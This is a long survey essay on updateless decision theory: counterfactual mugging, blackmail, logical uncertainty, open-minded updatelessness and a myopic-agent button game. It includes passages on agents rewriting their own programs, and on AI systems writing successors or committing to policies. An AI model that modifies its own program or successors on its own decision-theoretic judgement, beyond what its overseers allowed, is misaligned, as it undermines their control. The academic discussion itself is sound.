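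The same dispute arises over Omega. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) compares its position to the view that an agent should commit to paying if it can, but should refuse if it is "born into" the problem, facing the choice without ever having had a chance to commit. Committing is just one of the acts an agent can choose when it is available. If the chance to commit has passed or never came, DiGiovanni sees no reason for the agent to decide as if it could still commit.

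On Meacham's argument, this excuses a bad result by pointing to an ability the agent lacks. That criticism is much stronger in Eden than it is here, because Eve ends up in a state that she herself regards as a disaster. An agent that refuses Omega keeps its $100, doesn't think the result is bad, and can look back on the choice without regret.

DiGiovanni defends the position against a case in which updating leads to a certain loss. Scientists toss a coin on Sunday and put Beauty to sleep. They wake her on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, again on Tuesday. On Sunday they offer her a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. At each awakening they offer another that loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. They add a few cents to every bet so that she isn't indifferent. If she takes them all, she loses about $5 whether the coin lands heads (15 − 20) or tails (−15 + 5 + 5).

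Yet each bet can look good when she gets it. On waking, Beauty may think tails twice as likely as heads, since tails leads to twice as many awakenings. If she is also an EDT agent, she expects to make the same choice each time she wakes, so accepting has an expected value of

(1/3) × (−$20) + (2/3) × $10 = $0,

and the extra cents tip the balance. DiGiovanni replies that if Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, she will commit to taking only the first bet and lose nothing for certain. If she can't, then when she wakes she really does think the second bet favourable, and the fact that the whole series loses money is no reason to turn it down. That answer is consistent. It does mean accepting that an agent may walk knowingly into a sure loss by steps each of which is rational.

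In a symmetric version of Nesov's problem, refusing leaves the agent worse off whichever way the coin lands. After either result, Omega asks for $100 and then gives the agent $10,000 if it would have paid after the other result. An agent that pays in both cases always ends up with $9,900, while one that refuses in both cases ends up with nothing, so the refuser can no longer object that the money is in a branch that doesn't exist.

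But an updateful agent may be able to collect this money too. If an EDT agent sees heads and takes its willingness to pay as strong evidence that it would have paid after tails, it will pay, because in this game it can receive the $10,000 in the branch it is in. An agent that sees no connection between its responses to the two results will refuse. So the symmetric game gives an agent a selfish reason to consider how it would have acted on other evidence, whereas in Nesov's game an agent that has seen tails gains nothing by considering this.

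### Rewriting itself in advance

An agent that can alter its own program can, without a contract, turn itself into an agent that does whatever it would have wished to commit to. It doesn't have to foresee each problem separately. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) calls the result "Son of X", where X is the updateful theory the agent held when it made the change. This looks like a strong argument for paying, since an agent that starts out with CDT or EDT will reject updating by its own standards.

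The change covers fewer cases than it seems to, particularly for a CDT agent, whose rewritten successor, Son of CDT, pays only if Omega made its prediction after the rewrite. Suppose the agent can rewrite itself today so that it will pay after tails. If Omega is going to study its program tomorrow, the rewrite will cause Omega to predict payment, and is worth $4,950. If Omega made its prediction yesterday, the rewrite can't affect it. Promising to pay in that case would cost the agent $50 in expectation, just as writing "pay" on the card did in the earlier variant, so it won't write that promise into its successor.

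*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* points out that Son of EDT may pay in both cases, because the agent's choice to rewrite itself is evidence of what Omega had already predicted. If the original agent knew that the coin had landed tails before it rewrote itself, neither successor has any reason to pay, because by then even the original agent saw nothing to gain from a policy of paying.

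*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* shows why timing matters, using the example of a CDT agent that is about to play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Before it is copied, the agent can rewrite itself to cooperate. The copy will inherit the change, so both will do better than if they both defected. If the agent waits until the copy exists, its preferences are the same, but it treats the copy's program as beyond its influence, so it leaves itself unchanged and defects.

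The paper's retro blackmail case shows how someone could use this to exploit such an agent. A researcher obtains the program the agent started with. He can release a virus that will cost the agent $150 million unless it pays him $100 million, but he will release it only if he becomes confident that the agent will pay. After he takes the program and before he decides whether to release the virus, the agent can rewrite itself so that it never gives in.

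A CDT agent declines the chance to rewrite itself so that it never pays. The researcher is studying the old program, and nothing the agent does now can change what he finds there. If the virus comes anyway, an agent that never pays will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. An agent that was sure its copy would also decline the rewrite would therefore spend as much as $49 million to avoid it. The researcher sees all this in the program, releases the virus and collects the $100 million. An agent that regarded its own choice and the copy's as the output of one computation would accept the rewrite, and the researcher would not release the virus.

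A CDT agent will commit itself to paying predictors that haven't yet examined it, but it can't be relied on to reason its way to a general policy of paying Omega. Adopting the general policy requires a different view of what depends on its choice, which self-modification doesn't provide.

One reader replied to DiGiovanni by applying the point about self-modification to populations. If most agents would make themselves updateless when they could, most later agents will descend from ones that did, and it would be strange if almost none of them reasoned correctly. But a way of reasoning can be common without being rational, as Parfit's robber example shows. If there were enough such robbers, most parents might take the drug that makes them irrational.

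### Secrets and blackmail

Some people distrust any argument that depends on Omega. In the card game from *Embedded Agency*, Alice can choose to show Bob her card. Bob states a probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. The game works without Omega, as long as Bob understands how Alice thinks.

He also has a reason to be honest. Bob loses p² if the card is low and (1 − p)² if it is high. If he really thinks the card is high with probability q, his expected loss is

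q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is smallest when p = q. So he does best to say what he believes.

Alice might hope to compromise by showing only some of her low cards. Say that she shows a low card with probability s and never shows a high one. She then hides her card with probability (2 − s)/2, and a hidden card is high with probability 1/(2 − s). Her average loss is

(2 − s)/2 × 1/(2 − s)² = 1/(2(2 − s)).

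This comes to 25 cents if she never shows a low card, about 33 cents if she shows half of them, and 50 cents if she shows all of them. The more willing she is to show low cards, the more likely it is that a card she doesn't show is high.

Now suppose that she plays only once and is looking at a low card. Bob is in the next room and has already formed his view of her, so a CDT agent shows the card. An updateless agent keeps it hidden, because a habit of showing low cards would have made her lose more when she held a high one. *Embedded Agency* describes UDT as able to keep secrets for this reason, and says that people might do something similar without realising it.

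A critic can reply that people keep harmless secrets because they will have other secrets to keep later. That explains much ordinary discretion, but it doesn't apply to a game played only once, where the critic has to say that a rational Alice can't keep a secret from anyone who knows she is rational. I don't think this is absurd, and economists describe markets in which sellers disclose everything because buyers assume the worst about whatever is withheld. Still, it is an unwelcome conclusion, which someone can accept or reject without holding any view about supernatural predictors.

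The same reasoning that favours paying Omega can favour refusing to pay a blackmailer. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a simpler form of blackmail in which the agent has no chance to rewrite itself. A researcher who can predict the agent perfectly has a virus that will cost both of them at least $150 million unless the agent wires him $100 million within a day. He releases it only if he is quite sure of being paid. Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays because losing $100 million is better than losing at least $150 million. An agent that chooses between policies refuses, because the researcher won't release the virus if he predicts that the agent won't pay.

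The predictor can be fallible here too. If the researcher always blackmails payers and mistakenly blackmails refusers with probability e, refusing has the lower expected loss when $150 million × e is less than $100 million, so when e is below two thirds.

Schwarz thinks that a victim of blackmail should pay. In his example one dollar buys the blackmailer's silence and saves the victim from ruin, and he writes, "Of course you should pay!" *A reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"* answers that paying looks better only because Schwarz starts from the point at which the blackmail has already happened. What the victim wants above all is not to face blackmail in the first place, and agents who refuse seldom do. (Schwarz has a further case in which the agent's very existence depends on such a policy.)

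Refusing blackmail is easier to defend than paying Omega. If the predictor is perfect, a refuser never suffers the $150 million loss, because the threat never comes. A payer in Nesov's game hands over $100 in half of all cases, however good the predictor is. Someone might therefore refuse every blackmailer because refusers do better in the world they actually live in, and still refuse to pay Omega.

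William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* focuses on the rare case in which the predictor is wrong. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would take the right box. An FDT agent takes the left box, since a policy of doing so saves $100 in practically every case. MacAskill finds this plainly wrong because the agent can see the bomb and knows exactly what will happen.

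Defenders can say that an agent with this policy will almost certainly never see a bomb. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) attributes many such objections to misunderstanding the problems. Some critics may well forget that the prediction depends on the agent's policy. But a critic can understand this, calculate the value of each policy correctly, and still think that an agent looking at a bomb should spend $100 to live, because she doesn't think the value of a policy determines what the agent should do at that point.

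### Caring about the branch that did not happen

An agent might care what happens after heads, even though the coin landed tails. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* treats this as a separate reason for paying. It applies even to an agent born into the problem, which never had the chance to commit or rewrite itself. The agent can still update on the coin having landed tails. It pays because it values the $10,000 its counterpart would receive, and its choice bears on whether the counterpart receives it. An orthodox CDT agent would still refuse, because paying doesn't cause anything to happen in the other branch.

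The agent's concern for its counterpart need not be strong. Let w be the weight it gives to a dollar after heads, compared with a dollar in its own branch. It pays if w × $10,000 is more than $100, so any weight above 0.01 is enough. If Omega had offered only $101, the weight would have to be above about 0.99. A fully updateless agent follows the prior and pays in both versions, while an agent with only moderate concern for its counterpart pays in the first and refuses in the second.

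If this concern is a matter of values, the argument does not show that refusers are irrational, because a person who doesn't care about her counterpart is not making a mistake about how to choose. Nesov also set up his problem to exclude the obvious reason for such concern, by stipulating that practically no real counterpart gets the money. An agent may still value the merely possible money, but that is an unusual preference, and the argument for paying applies only to agents who share it.

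A defender of paying might answer that the agent did care about heads before the toss, when it gave both branches equal weight. If it stops caring after seeing tails, its values have changed, and its earlier self had good reason to prevent that. An opponent can reply that the earlier agent may have cared only about the actual world without knowing which world that was. It gave heads a weight of one half because heads had a probability of one half. When it sees tails, it applies the same values to better information. DiGiovanni takes this side, saying that the world in which the coin landed otherwise "simply doesn't exist".

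An expected utility calculation doesn't distinguish between an agent that cares only about the actual world but is uncertain which world that is, and an agent that cares to some degree about every possible world. Each branch enters the sum as a probability multiplied by a utility, and the same product can represent either agent. Before the toss, both would sign a contract to pay Omega if the coin lands tails. After tails, only the second agent still has a reason to pay that comes from its own values.

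Schmied suggests, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, that the question lies outside decision theory and that an agent who pays is doing something like cooperating with its past self. An agent who refuses could then be right that paying is a bad choice by its present beliefs and aims, and one who pays could also be right that there is something else to respect. But Nesov's agent has made no promise, and its past self never thought about Omega. What that past self would have wanted depends on how much we assume it knew and whether we assume it still regarded the coin as fair.

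## From which earlier point of view should the policy be judged?

An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best beforehand, so anyone using the theory has to specify when "beforehand" was and what the agent believed then. Nesov's problem leaves both questions open even though it calls the coin fair, because his agent hadn't heard of the game until the coin had landed and so never actually gave heads a probability of one half. Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) points out that anyone who applies UDT to the problem has to construct the prior. They are told that the coin landed tails, and they then write down a prior in which it might have landed heads.

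In the original game, the exact prior hardly matters because the prize is so much larger than the payment. If the earlier agent gave heads a probability of h, paying is the better policy when 10,000h exceeds 100(1 − h), which is true for any h above 1/101. For example, an agent that once gave heads a 2% chance should still pay.

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) makes the stakes equal. An urn holds either a red marble or a blue one. If the marble is blue, Omega asks for 1,000 units of utility. If it is red, Omega gives 1,000 units to an agent that would have paid. With equal stakes, the better policy depends on whether red was more likely than blue. But the agent has studied the urn for years, and its estimate of the probability of red has gone up and down. Other people have also been betting on the colour, and Omega shows the agent a chart of the betting prices.

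Suppose the probability of red was 60% in the spring and 40% in the autumn. The agent should pay if the policy is judged from the spring, but refuse if it is judged from the autumn. The usual advice is to use all the information one has, but that includes Omega's report that the marble is blue, so the agent would refuse whatever the chart shows. One reader answered that the relevant probability leaves out what Omega reveals. This rules out the latest point of view but doesn't settle which earlier one to use.

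### Predictors the agent has not met

An agent that is sure to meet either Omega or No-mega, the predictor that rewards refusers, should plan to pay only if No-mega's probability is below about 0.331. (If Omega asked for $1,000, the threshold would be 9/29, or about 0.310.)

Presumably the agent should have expected to meet neither Omega nor No-mega. Let a be the prior probability of playing Omega's game and b the prior probability of a visit from No-mega. Paying is better when b is less than 0.495a. Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, so an agent that gives each predictor a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing still has to estimate how likely one is relative to the other.

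The agent can't avoid this by adopting a separate rule for each predictor, because No-mega gives it nothing to decide. No-mega looks only at what the agent would do if Omega asked for payment, so any policy that collects from Omega forfeits No-mega's prize.

An updateless agent also can't use the fact that it has met Omega as a reason to dismiss No-mega, because both prizes lie in branches that its observations have ruled out. To count Omega's prize and ignore No-mega's, the agent has to judge its policy from a moment after Omega appeared and before the toss. That point of view is coherent, and most people probably adopt it when they first hear the problem. But UDT doesn't single it out, and Nesov's story contains no such moment, because Omega arrived with the coin already tossed.

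Demski's Lizard World raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. An agent's prior gives it a 50% chance of finding itself on Earth and a 50% chance of finding itself in a world run by lizards. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake, and they richly reward any agent whose policy is the one updateful decision theory would recommend if their reward were ignored. If an updateless agent expects one mugging on Earth, worth $4,950 on average to an agent that pays, it should refuse whenever the lizards would give more than $4,950. It would then refuse Omega even if it had lived on Earth all its life and had overwhelming evidence that there are no lizards, to get a reward that exists only in the lizard world.

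An agent could avoid this by starting with a narrow prior that includes Omega and no lizards. But agents need broad priors to learn, and a broad prior gives some weight to many strange worlds. Worlds that reward updating and worlds that punish it may roughly cancel out, but that would have to be shown for a particular prior. The usual statement that "UDT pays" assumes that nothing else in the prior interferes.

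### A coin made of mathematics

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov replaced the coin with a digit of pi. Omega reports that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8 and, because 8 is even, asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, provided that the agent would have paid if the digit were even. An agent that hasn't worked out the digit can give odd and even equal probability, and the policy of paying is again worth $4,950. But here no possible world contains the prize, because the digit couldn't have been odd.

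The variant makes Omega's task harder. Suppose the digit is the next one, which is 5. Because 5 is odd, Omega has a prize to award and must predict what the agent would do if the digit were even. An agent with a calculator might try to cheat by paying only if it calculates that the digit is odd. It would then behave like a payer whenever there was a prize to win, but would never have to hand over any money. Nesov's Omega guards against this by altering a copy of the agent's program so that the calculation returns "even", and then running the copy.

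One reader asked how Omega could do the same for the claim that 1 is even. Nesov replied that an agent's knowledge of a distant digit comes from one identifiable part of its program, whereas the fact that 1 is odd affects almost everything the agent thinks. This explains why the digit is easier to alter, but it doesn't show that there is only one correct way to do so. Two predictors might edit the program differently and disagree about whether the agent would pay.

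Omega could instead tell the agent that the digit is even and see how it responds. Omega can get a definite answer by running the agent's program on that input, but the test works as intended only if the agent doesn't check the digit. In the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a reader noted that an agent can't verify that an odd digit is even. Another suggestion was that Omega look for proofs of "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses", and go by the shorter proof. Both statements are provable when the digit is odd, because a false premise implies anything. But if the digit is easy to compute, there could be a short proof that it is odd, and an agent might lose the prize for reasons unrelated to its willingness to pay.

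Assuming, despite these difficulties, that Omega's prediction is well defined, should an agent that can compute the digit pay? *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues that it should, with the example of an AI that has to write a successor. The AI can't compute the millionth digit of pi, but its successor will be able to, and the successor will face Omega. The successor's winnings and losses go to the AI. Deciding whether the successor will pay if asked therefore amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The AI should accept, so it writes a successor that pays if asked, despite having proved that the digit is even. If an agent should always do what it would have committed itself to doing, it seems that it should keep giving weight to worlds it has proved impossible.

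The post calls this conclusion startling, since the digit may be as obvious to the successor as 2 + 2 = 4 by the time it pays. A reader gave a reason for refusing to pay. When an updateless agent makes an ordinary observation, it learns where it is among the worlds it cares about, but the collection of worlds stays the same. A proof can show that some worlds the agent had included never belonged in the collection. The agent then has a reason to revalue its whole policy, which it doesn't have when it only sees how a coin landed.

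This distinction is hard to rely on because the two kinds of ignorance can overlap. Another reader imagined an ordinary fact written on paper in a safe whose combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. Someone who can't solve the problem therefore doesn't know the fact. Similarly, Nesov stipulated that his original coin was deterministic, so a sufficiently powerful agent that knew the state of the world beforehand could have calculated that it would land tails. Whether the result counts as something to observe or something to compute seems to depend on the agent's abilities.

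### Refusing to calculate

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes a conflict between a "stupid" agent, which can't compute the digit and should pay, and a "smart" agent, which finds the digit obvious and should refuse. But a stupid agent asked to write a smart one will write one that pays. The notes conclude that an agent following the right theory should sometimes decline to calculate the digit and instead use a "logical prior" inherited from its less powerful creators. It should still calculate the digit when someone offers a plain bet on it.

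The workshop's first attempt at such a prior was a probability distribution over mathematical theories with no short proof of contradiction. It built up each theory by adding axioms one at a time, but could reach a point where adding a statement and adding its negation both produced a short contradiction. Another attempt scored theories by how many consistency checks they passed, but its definition of "A would imply B" allowed the same A to imply both a statement and its negation.

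The attempt that seemed to work samples proofs at random. The agent gives weight to several theories that may be inconsistent, such as ordinary arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is even" and ordinary arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is odd". To evaluate a program B, it samples valid proofs from these theories and keeps those that show what utility would result from running B. The probability of a given utility is the fraction of the kept proofs that derive it.

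The agent uses these values to choose which program to run next, so it can treat the two kinds of offer differently. Suppose someone offers an even-money bet of $100 on the digit and lets the agent pick a side. Guessing is worth nothing on average, but a program that calculates the digit and then bets is worth $100. When Omega asks for money, a program that calculates the digit and refuses if it is even is worth nothing, and a program that simply pays is worth $4,950. The agent therefore calculates the digit before betting but pays Omega regardless of the digit. All this depends on "a suitable prior", and the notes don't explain how to find one.

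In Demski's later idea of policy selection, the agent chooses a policy after a short stretch of reasoning, and that policy determines how it uses the results of longer reasoning. If the agent reasons for too long before choosing, it already knows the digit and refuses to pay, but if it stops too early, it may commit to a policy that a little more thought would have shown to be foolish.

Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) argues that no general rule removes this trade-off. Learning a fact helps an agent in many situations, but an agent that acts on the fact can lose the benefits of coordinating with versions of itself that would have learned something else. The agent can't avoid the trade-off by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, the coordination is already lost, and if it doesn't,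 the agent is just following its prior.

Yudkowsky objected in a comment on the post that an updateless agent never needs to remain ignorant, because it responds to each discovery as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said his point was about which discoveries the agent's actions should depend on. The agent has to decide this in advance from a prior, and agents with different priors will decide differently.

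A reader of Soto's post proposed, as a compromise, that an agent update on computations but not on observations. Such an agent pays Nesov's original Omega but refuses to pay the one that uses pi. A considerable advantage is that it never has a reason to avoid thinking. The reader accepted that it would lose money in a world full of muggings based on digits of pi, but doubted that such muggings would be common. Soto answered that the boundary between computation and observation isn't sharp, and that an agent that respected it might still lose out to agents that didn't.

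### Possibilities the earlier self never considered

So far, the earlier agent has assigned some probability to every relevant possibility, but a real agent may never have thought of Omega. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) distinguish this unawareness from uncertainty, where the agent has thought of a possibility and given it some probability. They worry about AI systems that commit to plans before they have thought of everything that matters.

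Their example is a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Alice's opponent predicts her policy perfectly and then moves first. If he expects her to dare no matter what he does, he swerves, and she gets 0. If he expects her to swerve when he dares, he dares, so she swerves and gets −1. If they crash, she gets −10. As long as Alice thinks this is the only kind of opponent, her best policy is always to dare.

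Then she sees her opponent dare, which her model of the game ruled out, and it occurs to her that he may be a "crazy" type who dares no matter what she does. If the prior probability of a crazy opponent is c, always daring is worth −10c, while swerving in response to a dare is worth −1. Swerving is better if c is above 0.1.

A closed-minded updateless agent keeps to its original plan and dares. An open-minded one follows the policy that is best under the prior it thinks it should have started with, given everything it can now conceive of. If Alice decides that she should have thought the two types equally likely, daring is worth −5, so she swerves. She has replaced a prior that left out a possibility, whereas ordinary updating would mean raising the probability of a crazy opponent because he dared.

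The first opponent can exploit this by daring, because he foresees that a dare will make Alice think of the crazy type and swerve. She then gets −1, where a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent whose awareness can grow sometimes can't both follow the policy that is best by its revised prior and avoid this kind of exploitation. They prefer following the revised prior, because a policy of never swerving leads to a crash whenever the opponent really is crazy.

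Nesov's agent is in a similar position when Omega introduces itself. If it is open-minded, it asks what probability it should have given to Omega, to No-mega and perhaps to lizards, had it thought of them. How it should answer is unclear. Under one popular rule, the ratios between old probabilities should stay the same when a new possibility turns up. An agent that had thought about Omega but not No-mega would then keep heads and tails equally likely, but the rule wouldn't determine whether No-mega's probability should be above or below 0.331.

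In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Richard Pettigrew applies the standard arguments for updating on evidence to growing awareness. These arguments support several different rules, and he concludes that reason constrains an agent much less tightly when its awareness grows than when it updates on evidence. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, Chloé de Canson (2024) disputes the common view that orthodox Bayesian theory can't accommodate such growth. Even if she is right, the agent must still decide how likely No-mega should have seemed.

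### Learning to pay

Demski also thinks that an updateless agent should sometimes revise its prior, but for a reason unrelated to new possibilities. In his variant, Omega returns every week and asks for another $100, always citing the same coin toss. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have brought $10,000 in each week that the agent would have paid after tails. If the first payment was a good bet according to the prior, so is every later one, and a classic UDT agent keeps paying forever. After a hundred weeks it has paid $10,000 because of what it would have received had the coin landed heads, and many people who would gladly have paid in the first week will have begun to feel foolish.

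He describes an alternative in which the agent chooses policies using the beliefs it held at an earlier time, and that time keeps moving forward. Suppose that in week t the agent uses its beliefs from week t/2. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, those beliefs never include the latest result, so the agent can keep paying. If Omega keeps using the coin it tossed in week 1, then from week 2 onwards those beliefs include the result, and the agent stops paying. Such an agent would also eventually forget about the lizards.

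Demski doesn't claim that this is the correct rule, and he considers an objection to it. An updateless agent acts against its interests in its own branch only when, by its prior, it gains more in other branches. A rule that stops it from doing so loses those gains, so the agent would have a motive to rewrite itself without the rule. Demski answers that this objection is only as strong as the prior it relies on. If an AI were unsure which of two priors its designers held, acting on an even mixture of the two might be catastrophic by the prior they did hold. The designers would then want the AI to find out which prior was theirs and drop the other. People are in much the same position, since they don't know exactly what their own priors are.

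He also suggests treating the prior as the result of a bargain between hypotheses, which would let the agent ignore a greedy one such as Lizard World. This idea fits the mugging poorly because the tails branch pays and gets nothing back. That branch would need a larger bargain in which it gained something elsewhere.

Learning also affects what we can conclude from a one-off encounter. Nesov's agent is certain that Omega is honest and predicts well, and that the coin was fair. An agent with no experience would have no grounds for these beliefs and no particular reason to act one way rather than another. A realistic agent would have acquired them from earlier dealings with predictors, from watching others or from trustworthy testimony, and it may have learned a way of responding at the same time. In a long series of muggings, each with a new coin toss, agents who pay visibly become rich, so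 an agent can learn to pay from experience alone.

This explains how an agent might come to pay, but a refuser can reply that in a series, a pattern of paying earns the agent real money later. Nesov excluded that ordinary motive by making the encounter unique. If the agent knows that this is the last mugging, the earlier ones may have given it a habit of paying but no reason to pay now. Still, the earlier muggings make it less obvious that the isolated case is the right test of a theory.

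### Pseudocausal problems

In 2025 the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy proposed a classification that shows what kind of problem an agent might learn to solve. Let C(π) be the event that the agent's behaviour is consistent with the policy π, and let P(E | π) be the probability of an event E if the agent follows π. (The bar here only marks which policy the agent follows.) A problem is formally causal if, for any two policies π and ρ,

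P(E | π) = P(E | ρ) for every event E inside both C(π) and C(ρ).

Under this condition, two policies can't lead to different results until the agent does something that one of them forbids. Nesov's problem doesn't meet this condition. After heads the agent makes no choice, so its behaviour is consistent with both paying and refusing. Yet the probability that the coin lands heads and the agent receives $10,000 is one half under the policy of paying and zero under the policy of refusing.

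Kosoy's weaker condition is pseudocausality. A problem is pseudocausal if policies π and ρ give every event the same probability whenever P(C(ρ) | π) = 1, meaning that an agent with policy π is certain to do nothing that ρ forbids. The results then can't depend on what the agent would do in a situation it has no chance of reaching. Nesov's problem meets this condition because, whichever policy the agent has, there is a 50% chance that the coin will land tails and the agent will do something the other policy forbids.

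In transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, by contrast, the outcome depends on a choice in a situation that a two-boxer never reaches. An agent that would take both boxes on seeing the million never sees it, so its behaviour always fits the policy of leaving the $1,000 behind, but only an agent that really has that policy gets the million. The problem becomes pseudocausal if the predictor sometimes fills the box for a two-boxer by mistake. All six theories compared earlier treat transparent Newcomb and the mugging alike, but the mugging is easier for a learner in this respect, because a refuser faces Omega's request half the time.

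Kosoy uses the distinction in a decision theory based on infra-Bayesianism, which she helped to develop. An infra-Bayesian agent can hold a set of probability distributions without saying how likely each is, and it judges a policy by the distribution under which the policy does worst. Her agent doesn't need to know what would follow if its decision function had a different output, which is the supposition that causes problems for FDT. She states a theorem that covers Nesov's problem. If the problem is repeated often enough, her theory recommends paying, as FDT does. The theorem requires the repetition, so someone who refuses to pay in a single encounter can still accept it.

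Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a simple agent of this general kind and found that it chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem. When an observation rules out some branches, the agent's update rule moves their value into a separate term, whereas ordinary updating would discard it. If we apply this idea to Nesov's coin and calculate the term for each policy, an agent that has seen tails values paying at $4,950, which is −$50 for its own branch plus $5,000 carried over from heads. This is the same value as before the toss, and refusing is still worth nothing.

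The rule preserves an earlier valuation but doesn't specify which one. Judging policies by their worst case doesn't help an agent that can't say how likely No-mega is, either. Paying is worth $4,950 if the predictor is Omega and nothing if it is No-mega, while refusing is worth nothing with Omega and $10,000 with No-mega. The worst case is zero for both policies, so the agent still needs some idea of the odds to choose between them.

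## When does an agent gain by sparing or helping its successors?

An agent that helps its successor gets nothing back, because its own episode will be over. It can gain only from what its predecessor did, so a selfish agent has a reason to help only if its choice is connected with its predecessor's. The agent may or may not know what its predecessor did, or, as in Nesov's problem, the other instance may belong to a branch that never happened. A theory may recommend helping in one of these situations but not in another.

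### The button game

*Open Problems with Myopia* (2021), a post about whether myopic AI agents would be safe, describes a small game that makes the differences easy to calculate. In each episode, an agent can press a button that gives it +1 reward and gives the agent in the next episode −10. If it doesn't press the button, nothing happens. Each agent wants only the highest reward for its own episode.

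Pressing seems obviously right for such an agent, because it improves the agent's payoff by 1 whatever its predecessor did. If the predecessor pressed, the agent gets −9 by pressing and −10 by refraining. If the predecessor refrained, the agent gets 1 by pressing and 0 by refraining. But if every agent presses, every agent after the first gets −9, whereas if every agent refrains, they all get 0.

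A CDT agent presses, since nothing it does now can change the previous episode. An EDT agent considers what its choice would tell it about its predecessor. Let p₁ be the probability that the predecessor pressed, given that this agent presses, and p₀ the same probability given that it refrains. The two options are then worth

Pressing: 1 − 10p₁

Refraining: −10p₀

so refraining is better when p₁ − p₀ is greater than 0.1. For example, if pressing would make the agent 60% confident that its predecessor pressed, and refraining would make it 40% confident, pressing is worth −5 and refraining −4. If the agents are practically copies, pressing is worth about −9 and refraining about 0. This is the +9 that the post gives as the benefit of refraining, though no agent ever receives a reward of 9.

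The post calls this reasoning superrationality, Douglas Hofstadter's term for cooperating because similar reasoners can be expected to make the same decision. (At one point it says superrational agents press the button, which must be a slip for refraining.) It also imagines a deal in which each agent refrains if and only if its predecessor refrained. The agents can't negotiate this deal because the predecessor has already finished. The deal wouldn't be enough anyway, because its terms are also met if every agent presses. A superrational agent needs only good grounds for thinking that whatever persuades it also persuaded its predecessor.

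An FDT agent also refrains, just as it cooperates with a twin in the prisoner's dilemma. The arithmetic is the same in Carlsmith's example, where each day's agent can take 1 for itself or give 10 to the next day's agent. An EDT agent gives if doing so raises by more than 0.1 the probability that its predecessor gave.

The first agent has no predecessor, so it gains 1 by pressing and will press if it knows that it is first. If the second agent knows its own position, it can infer that the first pressed regardless, so it has no reason to refrain either, and the same argument applies to the third. Agents that can count their episodes may therefore all end up pressing. Cooperation is more secure among agents that can't count them. Suppose an agent thinks it has a probability f of being first, and is sure that any predecessor chose as it does. Refraining is then better whenever 10(1 − f) is greater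 than 1, that is, whenever f is below 0.9.

### Seeing what the predecessor did

Now suppose that before each agent chooses, a screen shows it what its predecessor did. Once an EDT agent has looked, p₁ and p₀ are equal. Both are 1 if the screen shows a press and 0 if it doesn't. The agent's choice is no longer evidence about what its predecessor did, so it presses regardless of what the screen shows.

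If all the agents reason this way, every agent after the first gets −9, while the same agents without a screen could have gotten 0. An EDT agent that expects its predecessor to have treated the screen as it does would give up almost 9 units of reward to have the screen switched off before looking at it.

An updateless agent chooses one rule that covers both things the screen might show, and it knows its predecessor followed the same rule. If the rule is to refrain whatever the screen shows, every agent gets 0. The agent therefore refrains even when it sees that its predecessor refrained and that pressing would bring a free unit of reward. Transparent Newcomb has the same structure, where the million dollars corresponds to the predecessor's restraint.

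In the button game, an updateless agent that has just lost 10 to its predecessor should still give up 1 to spare its successor. Retaliation works in a repeated prisoner's dilemma because it punishes the player who defected, but in the button game it punishes the next agent. Suppose one agent presses by accident. If the rule is always to refrain, the next agent loses 10 and no one else is harmed. If the rule is to copy one's predecessor, every later agent presses too and gets −9. The threat of retaliation also wouldn't deter a myopic presser, which doesn't care what happens after its episode.

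*Two Types of Updatelessness* draws a distinction that helps explain why this is easier to accept than paying Omega. In "all-upside" cases, an agent does better in its own situation by following the policy it would have chosen earlier. The example is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to work out what the predictor forecast. In "mixed-upside" cases such as counterfactual mugging, the gain goes to other possible selves, and whether it is a gain at all depends on the prior. The button game with a screen is an all-upside case if the agents share a rule, because those that refrain will find that their predecessors refrained too. They then get 0 instead of −9, which is better whatever the prior.

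A reader of the post objected that the gains go to different possible selves in both types of case. The reader argued that an agent that chooses differently in Agent Simulates Predictor removes the situation it is in, whereas Nesov's agent is still in its situation after tails whatever it decides. If this is right, an agent that shares a rule perfectly with its predecessor can't see the predecessor show restraint and then press the button itself. An updateful agent will reply that it can see the screen and has a working button. Schwarz would presumably want it to press with or without the screen, since he calls FDT's recommendations insane both in the prisoner's dilemma with a twin and in transparent Newcomb.

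### An instance that never existed

The button game can also be changed to resemble Nesov's problem. Before the episode, a fair coin toss determines which of two versions the agent faces. After tails, the agent has a button that gives it +1. After heads, there is no button, and the agent loses 10 if a perfect predictor forecast that it would have pressed after tails. Before the toss, the policy of pressing was worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.5 and refraining was worth 0, but now that the coin has landed tails, pressing gains 1.

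An EDT agent presses here for the same reason that it refuses to pay Omega. In the screen case, an agent that refrained had already benefited from the rule it was following, but after tails, the agent has gained nothing from refraining and never will.

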